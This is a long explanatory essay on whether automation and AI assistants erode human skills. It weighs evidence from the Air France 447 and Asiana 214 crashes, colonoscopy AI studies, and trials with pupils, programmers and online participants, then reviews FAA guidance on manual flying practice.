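| 0 seconds | Starts to roll to the right | The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
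| 11 seconds | Climbing | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | At about 37,000 feet and still climbing, with the left-hand speed display working again | The other copilot has asked for a descent several times, and the pilot flying has lowered the nose, but not enough |
| 46 seconds | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up again |
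| 1 minute 37 seconds | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Hits the sea | |

Everyone on board died. Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning.

The pilot's inputs caused the climb. The BEA simulated the flight and found that if he had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but stayed at almost the same altitude.

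Neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is very small. They had no chance to learn it at work either, because airliners cruise on autopilot. The apparent failure of their hand-eye flying skills therefore reflects a skill they never learned rather than one they lost.

Stall recovery is a more plausible example of a lost skill, because pilots learn it in their first few hours of training. The pilot flying also had a glider licence, so he had certainly flown without an autopilot. Since basic training, the copilots had practised stalls in only one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with plenty of notice. The pilot flying had taken that course in 2004. He may well have forgotten some of it, but autopilots were not the main reason he hadn't practised, since airline pilots hardly ever get close to a stall on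 ordinary flights.

He may also not have known that the aircraft was stalling. At one point he said he had the impression they were going fast, cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, as if the aircraft were going too fast. The flight director's commands had disappeared and come back, and they sometimes called for the nose to go up. The computers had also switched off the protections that normally prevent a stall, and the BEA suggests he may still have believed the aircraft couldn't stall.

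The stall warning was misleading. By design, it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the sensor readings it relied on as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

The BEA's list of causes includes missing training, surprise and poor cockpit displays, but not the loss of a skill the pilots once had. Elsewhere it writes that training practices limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic flying skills, which covers both never learning a skill and losing it. It also cites an internal Air France review, which found that long-haul pilots and pilots who had joined airlines straight from training sometimes flew poorly. The long-haul pilots may have lacked practice, while the others may never have learned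 as much. The pilot at the controls flew long-haul routes and had made one landing in the previous 30 days. That was fewer than the average among the long-haul captains whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested, although landings give little practice for hand flying at 35,000 feet.

The BEA also studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time. Nine crews got a stall warning, four didn't identify the problem, and none appears to have carried out the official procedure. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and apart from five deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

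Failing to follow the procedure was therefore normal and can't explain the crash by itself. In 2003, both pilots of a Brazilian A330 also pulled the nose up after a similar failure, one of them with the stick all the way back. But they pushed the nose firmly down when the stall warning sounded, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul with 307 people on board crashed on its approach to San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was experienced but still training as a 777 captain, and the instructor beside him was on his first flight in that role. *Operational Factors*, the investigator's slides for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), notes that the trainee had never made a visual approach outside the simulator without a glideslope, a radio signal that shows pilots the correct descent path. According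 to the Flight Safety Foundation, he felt stressed about having to control the descent without this signal.

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes how the crew lost track of the speed. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the correct path. The pilot selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so it started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled the speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

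At 500 feet the speed was the correct 137 knots but falling fast. The engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700, so the crew should have abandoned the landing. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

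The crew might have prevented the crash by using the switches slightly differently. After disconnecting the autopilot, they turned each flight director off and one back on, but the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots.

An experienced pilot doesn't forget that an aircraft needs thrust, though ABC News presents the question at the hearing as why none of the pilots knew enough about manual flight to "simply throttle up". The NTSB found that the pilot flying had misunderstood when the autothrottle controlled the speed, so he had never properly learned how the automation worked. It also found that the crew failed to monitor the speed, partly because they relied on the automation and partly because they were tired and busy. This attention lapse resembles the missed faults in Parasuraman and colleagues' gauge experiments.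 According to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*, the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the pilots had "over-relied on automated systems that they didn't fully understand".

There is also some evidence of weak hand flying. The investigator's slides describe the pilot as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". He stopped adjusting the trim, which relieves pressure on the control column, once the speed fell below 170 knots. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its crews usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that with more chances to fly the 777 by hand in training, the pilot would most likely have used the trim better, noticed the falling speed and added power. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to allow more manual flying in training and on passenger flights.

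Here the NTSB directly links a crash to a lack of hand flying, though this is the investigators' judgement rather than a measurement. It also points more to missed learning than to lost skill, because the pilot never had that practice on the 777. He may have flown better by hand earlier in his career, but the NTSB's account includes no earlier test of his skills for comparison.

### Emergencies that come as a surprise

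The BEA blames the Air France pilot's first abrupt movements largely on shock, made worse by his lack of high-altitude training. It believes any crew would have been surprised. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but the exercises follow a set scenario and the pilots more or less know which failures are coming.

In a 2013 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, airline pilots handled familiar emergencies well when they expected them and worse when they didn't. Forgetting the practised response can't explain the difference, because the pilots could carry it out when they knew what was coming.

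In a real emergency, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is before starting the right procedure. Pilots don't practise this when they are told in advance which failure to expect, so some mistakes that seem to come from surprise may come from a lack of practice. Similarly, full marks on a simulator test with a predictable failure may not show how a pilot would cope with an unexpected one in flight.

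Surprise and skill decay can also make each other worse. The BEA notes that strong emotion makes it harder to recall information, and that crews need to rehearse their first actions until they become reflexes. Under stress, a pilot is probably more likely to forget a half-remembered procedure than one practised last week.

Asiana 214 fits this explanation less well. An NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation lists surprise among the problems on that flight, but no equipment failed before the impact, and the cockpit displays showed the crew their speed accurately throughout the approach.

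### What the official reviews found

A joint group set up by two US aviation safety bodies examined accidents, major incidents, pilots' incident reports and observations of ordinary flights, and interviewed airlines and manufacturers. Its members came from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and from airlines, manufacturers, universities and a pilots' union.

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) found weaknesses in how pilots recover from stalls, manage speed and height, and take over from automation. It also lists the "definition, development, and retention" of manual skills as a weakness, which doesn't show whether pilots lost these skills or never fully learned them. One theme of the group's work is the degradation of pilots' knowledge and skills, which it presents as a concern rather than a measured decline.

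Several of its other findings are closer to what happened on Asiana 214 than to a loss of hand-eye skills. Pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to step in. They also continued to confuse autopilot modes and make mistakes programming the flight computer.

In January 2016, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation published *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, an audit that Congress had requested. It cites the Federal Aviation Administration's estimate that pilots use automation for 90 per cent of flight time. It warns that pilots who usually fly this way can make errors when something unexpected happens or when they switch to manual flying.

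The auditors were checking how well the FAA supervises airlines, not measuring pilots' skills. According to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016), they interviewed managers at nine airlines randomly selected from 81. Random selection helps make the nine representative, but managers can only describe their training programmes, and those descriptions don't show how well the pilots fly.

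The main finding of an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, according to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016), was that the FAA had no sufficient process for assessing whether pilots could monitor automation and fly by hand. If so, the FAA's assessments were a poor basis for judging whether those skills had declined. The Christian Science Monitor's *Do pilots rely too much on automated flying?* quotes the audit's warning about "diminished manual flying skills" and its reference to several recent accidents. One of these was Asiana 214, so citing both that crash and the audit as evidence of deskilling partly counts the same event twice.

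### Why counting accidents cannot settle it

A review of accidents starts with flights that went badly, so it can't show how often pilots with the same weaknesses landed safely. If half of all crashes involved a handling error, half of the emergencies that crews survived might have involved one too.

The BEA studied speed failures on other flights, including 13 in which the crew apparently ignored the official procedure and survived. The crash of Air France 447 therefore can't show by itself that ignoring the procedure is usually fatal. The 13 flights can't show how likely a crash was either, because the BEA chose events for which it had a report from the crew, which excludes crashes that killed the whole crew.

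Accidents would tend to happen during hand flying even if pilots had lost no skill. Autopilots fly the calm hours and often disconnect when something breaks, so pilots fly by hand in the most difficult moments.

To blame automation for handling errors, we would also need to know how common they were before it. Pilots made very similar errors before the modern cockpit. In December 1974, ice blocked the Pitot probes of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 over New York State. The crew responded to the false speed readings by pulling the nose up, and the plane stalled and crashed. One accident can't show how common such errors were.

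The way people classify errors has also changed. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group notes that pilots of older aircraft sometimes tuned a radio to the wrong frequency, and that this counted as a navigation error even when the autopilot was flying. A pilot who types the wrong waypoint into a flight computer today may be making much the same mistake, but it is likely to be classified as an automation error. A rise in automation errors could therefore be partly due to the change in classification.

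Even in a perfect investigation, investigators would find it hard to tell whether a pilot's skills had declined. A flight recorder can show how the pilot moved the controls, but not how well the same pilot would have flown ten years earlier.

### Why the falling accident rate proves little

The same working group wrote in 2013 that the accident rate in commercial aviation was the lowest it had ever been. It credited better aircraft, training, procedures and safety data, among other things. Systems that warn crews of nearby terrain, for example, had greatly reduced the risk of pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground.

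A falling accident rate doesn't show that pilots have kept their skills, or that losing them does no harm. To take an invented example, suppose that pilots of older airliners had to rely on their flying skills in an emergency on 1,000 of every million flights, and failed once in every 1,000 emergencies. That gives one crash per million flights. New aircraft then reduce the number of emergencies to 100 per million flights, but the pilots' skills decline and they fail three times in every 1,000 emergencies. The crash rate still falls to 0.3 per million flights.

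Suppose new aircraft cut the accident rate by 70 per cent, even though their pilots are three times as likely to fail in an emergency. Over 30 million flights a year, the old aircraft would have crashed 30 times and the new ones would crash nine times. If the pilots had kept their skills, there would be only three crashes, so six of the nine would be due to lost skill, even though the new aircraft were much safer overall.

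The same rate of 0.3 would result if the pilots had lost no skill and the new aircraft got into trouble on 300 of every million flights. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to count the emergencies that crews handled successfully as well as the crashes. The working group found very few data sources that record these successes.

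## What happens when an AI assistant is taken away

Researchers have now taken AI assistants away from doctors, pupils, programmers and paid volunteers and tested how well they work unaided. Crash investigators can't retest the pilots in this way.

### Detection rates in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines a patient's large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, but the measure is crude, because a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three scores the same as one who finds all four. The rate also depends on the patients, because men and older people have more adenomas.

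At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

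Before doctors had the AI tool, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) on days without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The patients' age and sex don't explain the fall either. There were more men in the later period, which should have raised the detection rate. The doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 per cent of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to produce the whole fall, but the median age only went from 62 to 59.

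Other changes are harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, and they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had been referred. All four clinics introduced the tool within three weeks of each other, so the study had no clinic without AI for comparison.

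The rate fell in all four clinics, but most in the two that had started highest. In one of those two, it dropped by 12 percentage points from 39.7 per cent. Some of that may be regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months is partly luck and the next three are likely to be more ordinary.

The detection rate on the days with AI was also puzzlingly low. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points. In the Polish clinics the rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse and the AI made up only part of the loss. But the rate would also have been low, with or without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

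Even if the AI did cause the fall, skill decay is an unlikely reason, because the doctors kept practising without it, averaging 42 colonoscopies each without AI in the first period and 34 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be closer to a lapse in attention than a loss of skill, and it might disappear once the AI was permanently removed.

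### Doctors in Norway after the AI was removed

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when AI is permanently removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

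The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth. The Norwegian figures count any polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not tested |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not tested | 27.2% |
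| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not tested | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors found almost as many polyps after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. The interval around their result runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, which is compatible with a small loss but not with one as large as the Polish average.

This was in one respect a harder test than the Polish one, because the doctors used AI throughout the middle phase instead of on alternate days. But the AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to use it properly, in which case they wouldn't have come to depend on it. The doctors also did an average of about 170 colonoscopies each after the AI was removed, so a dip in the first few would hardly affect the overall result.

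The seven inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After it was removed, they did about as well as they had at the start, once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. They may still have missed some learning, because they had gained well over a year of experience by the last phase, and trainees who never had AI might have improved more. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

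Two other studies also give little sign of harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall over three years of using AI, although the doctors may have been improving anyway. An editorial on that research, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". In Poland, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

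The medical evidence that experts lose skill rests heavily on the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

The evidence of missed learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly chosen who gets the AI. The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared pupils who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, with a tutoring version, or with no AI. Both chatbots used GPT-4, but the tutoring version gave hints instead of answers. PsyPost reports that nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part, in four 90-minute sessions.

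KQED reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, and those with the tutor solved 127 per cent more. In the test afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the tutor group scored about the same as pupils who had practised without it, and the plain chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower.

Suppose the pupils without AI solved 40 out of 100 practice problems and scored 40 out of 100 in the test. The plain chatbot group would have solved 59 problems and scored 33, and the tutor group would have solved 91 and scored 40. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have thought the plain chatbot group had learned more than the pupils without AI, when it had learned less.

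According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned.

The hints prevented the harm, but they didn't help pupils learn more, even though these pupils got more than twice as many practice problems right. Other hints have increased learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with no hints, hints by human tutors or hints by ChatGPT. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though it didn't differ significantly from the group with human hints. AI help therefore doesn't have to reduce learning, but much depends on whether it leaves the learner with something to work out.

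### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among working programmers. The 52 participants used Python, a common programming language, but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

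Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other code runs. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of 0.74. The standard formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.3 for that effect, so the loss could be small or very large. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 per cent of the quiz, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 per cent. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, in one case six minutes on a single question.

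The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, which they had to fix on their own, compared with one for those with AI. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, so this result is more tentative than the overall gap.

They also watched recordings of the AI group at work and sorted 24 people by how they used the assistant.

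| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
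| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These scores average 51 per cent, which would put the programmers without AI at about 66 to 68 per cent. The people who asked the AI only about concepts therefore learned about as much as those who had no AI. They took only a couple of minutes longer than the people who had the AI write everything. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it did not noticeably change quiz scores.

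The highest score comes from just two people. Nobody was assigned a way of working, so curious or capable programmers may ask better questions and also do better in quizzes. The table offers good ideas for an experiment, but it doesn't show that a programmer who changed habits would gain 30 points.

Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to run an unaided test online. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

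Their assistant answered questions in a chat window, and they expected people to learn even less from tools that do more of the work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asking 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent built better pages in less time, but they knew much less about their own code afterwards (an effect size above 0.8).

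Half of the questions asked students to recognise pieces of their code, which is harder for someone who didn't write it. In a more practical test, students had to add new features, such as a reset button, with only the limited chatbot for help. The agent's users did slightly better, if anything. They did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of their first page, but that adjustment removes a real benefit, because the agent had made those pages good. These students lacked knowledge of one program, but the experiment didn't test whether they had become worse programmers.

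Not all studies of beginners find harm. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites an experiment with 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which access to a code generator did not damage learning.

In other research on professionals, AI left no lasting benefit and no clear damage. Shen and Tamkin cite Wiles and colleagues, who gave AI to consultants without technical training and compared it to an exoskeleton because the consultants could do data science only while they had it. A consultant who never knew data science has lost nothing, but an employer who saw only the aided work might believe the consultant had learned it.

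### Giving up on fractions

An unaided test measures effort as well as ability. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) separated the two by letting people skip problems. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had an assistant, based on GPT-5, that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The second experiment repeated this with fractions, and the third with reading comprehension.

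| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Effect size for solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first result is inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a threshold that was easy to reach with an assistant that gave the answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak performers stayed in the AI group. The repeat experiment replaced the rule with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. An effect size of about 0.2 is therefore the best estimate for fractions.

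In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in problems solved. Some people had apparently stopped trying, although the difference in skipping was not significant in the repeat experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before.

Giving up is not one of the four kinds of skill loss, because someone who skips a sum may still know how to do it. Participants had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. A pupil in an exam or an accountant at work might try harder.

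Skill decay can't explain the rest of the gap, because people don't forget fractions after ten minutes without practice. The people without AI had just done a dozen problems and seen the correct answer whenever they made a mistake, a refresher that many people with AI had missed.

In the repeat experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent for people who never had AI. This fits the results with pupils and programmers, but selection probably plays a part. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89 per cent, well above both figures. An unused assistant can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. These groups' scores on the test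 beforehand didn't differ significantly, but the test had only three easy problems.

### What "Your Brain on ChatGPT" measured

The best-known claim about AI and lost ability comes from weaker evidence than any of these trials. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had three groups of 18 people write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. They recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and asked people about their essays. Only 18 of the 54 people took part in a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without help and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. This was the only session that tested anyone unaided after using AI.

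While they had the tool, ChatGPT users showed weaker links between signals from different parts of the brain. They also felt less ownership of their essays and were worse at quoting from them. People can be expected to struggle to quote sentences they didn't write. The poor quoting shows that they learned less about one essay, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at writing.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that headlines about AI making people stupid and lazy went viral within weeks. Chow wrote in Time that ChatGPT users "got lazier with each subsequent essay", but noted that the sample was small and the paper had not been peer-reviewed. In their FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT", the researchers ask journalists not to use words like "stupid", "brain rot" or "harm".

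Even sceptical coverage could overstate the evidence. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* still suggests that AI used in place of thinking "might prevent users from learning anything at all". It mentions that in the fourth session, memory-related brain waves seemed weaker in former ChatGPT users than in people who had switched to ChatGPT. But the people who had switched were using ChatGPT during that session, so the difference could come from what each group was doing that day. It would be fairer to compare the former ChatGPT users with people writing their fourth essay in a row without tools.

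In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study like this would need about 159 people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is a demanding standard. They also found that the paper doesn't clearly explain how it corrected for up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings. The paper also gives opposite results in two places for which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session.

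Stanković and colleagues point out that people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used no tools. This suggests that not every outside aid weakens people's memory of their own writing.

### Studies over months and years

Few studies have followed AI users for more than a few hours. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT still did worse some time after the coursework.

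The largest data set covers 3.2 million interactions with an online tutoring system over ten years. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, describes the analysis. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could most easily do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. FutureEd discusses what appears to be the same research, a June 2026 working paper called *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, and warns that it doesn't settle how much students use AI or how much AI harms their learning.

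Supervised questions are a strength because students can't ask a chatbot for the answers. But ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so the researchers couldn't randomly choose who had it, and other things happened in those ten years, including the pandemic. Even if ChatGPT is the cause, the result is missed learning rather than lost skill, because students who skip the practice don't develop the skill in the first place.

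Pooled results don't settle the question of time either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that AI's effects on learning didn't differ significantly with the length of the study or the way researchers measured learning. However, the length of a study is different from the time between losing the AI and taking the test. Whether students could use AI during the test also matters more here than the kind of test, such as an essay or a multiple-choice exam. In the calculator research, most of the gain in computation disappeared when pupils took the test without a calculator.

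### The same four causes with older tools

AI looks more like GPS than like the calculator when it comes to missed learning. Pupils in ordinary classes who used calculators did about as well as others when working on paper, whereas the Turkish pupils with a plain chatbot did clearly worse. One likely reason is that a calculator does only the arithmetic, so the pupil still has to read the problem and decide what to calculate. A chatbot can take the whole problem and return the solution, much as GPS makes every decision on a route. The most similar result for calculators comes from third-graders who didn't yet know their times tables and learned less by reading answers off the display.

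The length of the studies may also matter. Most of the calculator experiments were far longer than the chatbot trial, which had four sessions, and they left time for plenty of ordinary teaching. Teachers may learn to use chatbots better, as many did with calculators, or pupils may rely on chatbots more when nobody is watching.

Selection bias is a smaller problem here than in research on GPS, because the main experiments randomly assigned who got the AI. It is still a problem when researchers compare people who asked for answers with people who asked for explanations, because participants chose which to ask for.

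The evidence for skill decay is much weaker for AI than for autopilots. Long-haul pilots have had years with little hand flying, and they fly less precisely than colleagues who land more often. The Polish doctors had used AI for about three months and still did many colonoscopies without it. A study closer to the pilot research would compare doctors who have used AI on nearly every patient for five years with equally experienced doctors at clinics that never bought it. If the AI users did worse, retesting them after a few weeks of unaided work would help show whether they had lost the skill or only the habit of looking carefully.

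## What has been shown to keep skills alive

Practicing without the tool is the obvious way to keep a skill. Aviation is the best place to look for evidence that this works, because the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has urged airlines for years to let their pilots fly by hand.

### What the regulator asks of pilots

An early step was the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a short safety alert in which the regulator encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when they weren't busy. Analysts had found an increase in handling errors, though the alert doesn't give figures for it, and the FAA worried that constant use of automation could make pilots worse at recovering quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble.

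By 2017, when the FAA published *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, it had added several hand-flown manoeuvres to the training that airlines must provide. These include recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 faced. The FAA also advised airlines to encourage pilots to occasionally fly an entire departure or arrival by hand. But it told them not to set quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence".

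The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the FAA lists as active, repeats the warning about quotas. It describes rules that require US airlines to train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, but its own advice on how much hand flying to allow on ordinary flights is not binding.

None of these three documents reports a test of whether the advice has improved anyone's flying. The best evidence for it comes from studies by Ebbatson and by Haslbeck and colleagues, which found that pilots with more recent practice fly more precisely. This supports practice in general, but the studies didn't assign pilots to practise, so they can't show how much a new policy would help or justify a specific figure such as ten hours a month. An airline could find out by choosing half of its pilots at random to fly one extra approach by hand each month, then testing everyone in a simulator after a year.

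How pilots fly by hand also matters. The FAA's examples of useful practice include hand flying with the flight director on, which means the pilot follows commands on a display. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep pilots good at scanning the instruments. An airline could therefore follow the FAA's advice while its pilots hardly ever practised scanning.

### How often to practise

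Casner and colleagues report that US pilots can go six months without flying before they lose the right to fly on instruments. The exact limit is a judgement, because the old flying experiment that guided regulators tested only one gap, of about four months, and couldn't have shown whether instrument skills become unsafe after three months, six or twelve.

Casner and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that hand-eye skills need thorough training at first and then only occasional practice, while cognitive skills need frequent practice however well pilots first learned them. One likely reason is that the instruments prompt pilots to use their hand-eye skills. A pilot who sees a needle drift knows to correct the course, but nothing on a paper chart reminds the pilot to check it again. This would fit the 747 pilots' errors with beacons and charts.

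Some cognitive skills last longer than a few months. Boet and colleagues reported in an anaesthesia journal in 2011 that people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. Casner and colleagues cite this study to support the claim that cognitive skills deteriorate, although its title indicates that the skills were retained.

An invented example shows how an airline might set a schedule. Suppose pilots score 95 per cent on both hand flying and fault diagnosis after training, and the airline wants them to stay above 80. Without practice, the hand-flying score falls by 1 per cent of its current value each month and the diagnosis score by 4 per cent. Hand flying would then take about 17 months to reach 80, and diagnosis just over four. If a two-hour session restores either skill to 95 per cent, the airline could choose between these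 schedules:

| Schedule | Training hours a year | Lowest hand-flying score | Lowest diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills once a year | 4 | 84% | 58% |
| Hand flying once a year, diagnosis every four months | 8 | 84% | 81% |
| Both skills every four months | 12 | 91% | 81% |

The middle schedule meets the standard with a third fewer hours than the last one, but that result depends heavily on the assumed rates of forgetting. If skill at diagnosis faded by 6 per cent a month instead of 4, the score would fall to 74 per cent before each session. Nobody has measured these rates in airline pilots. Forgetting also often starts quickly and then slows down, so the first refresher might need to come sooner.

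More frequent sessions won't help much if they cover the wrong things, as the 747 pilots' practice with puzzling instrument readings suggests. The FAA notes in its 2022 guidance that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that the exercises may not reveal their true skill. It suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, autothrottle or guidance from air traffic control. The advice is sensible, but the FAA cites no trial showing that pilots trained this way handle real surprises better.

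Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could practise cognitive skills on a computer-based simulator, which would be much cheaper than a full cockpit. They cite a study by Taylor and colleagues on how well training on a personal computer carries over to flying. This is encouraging, but learning a new skill on a computer is different from keeping up an old one.

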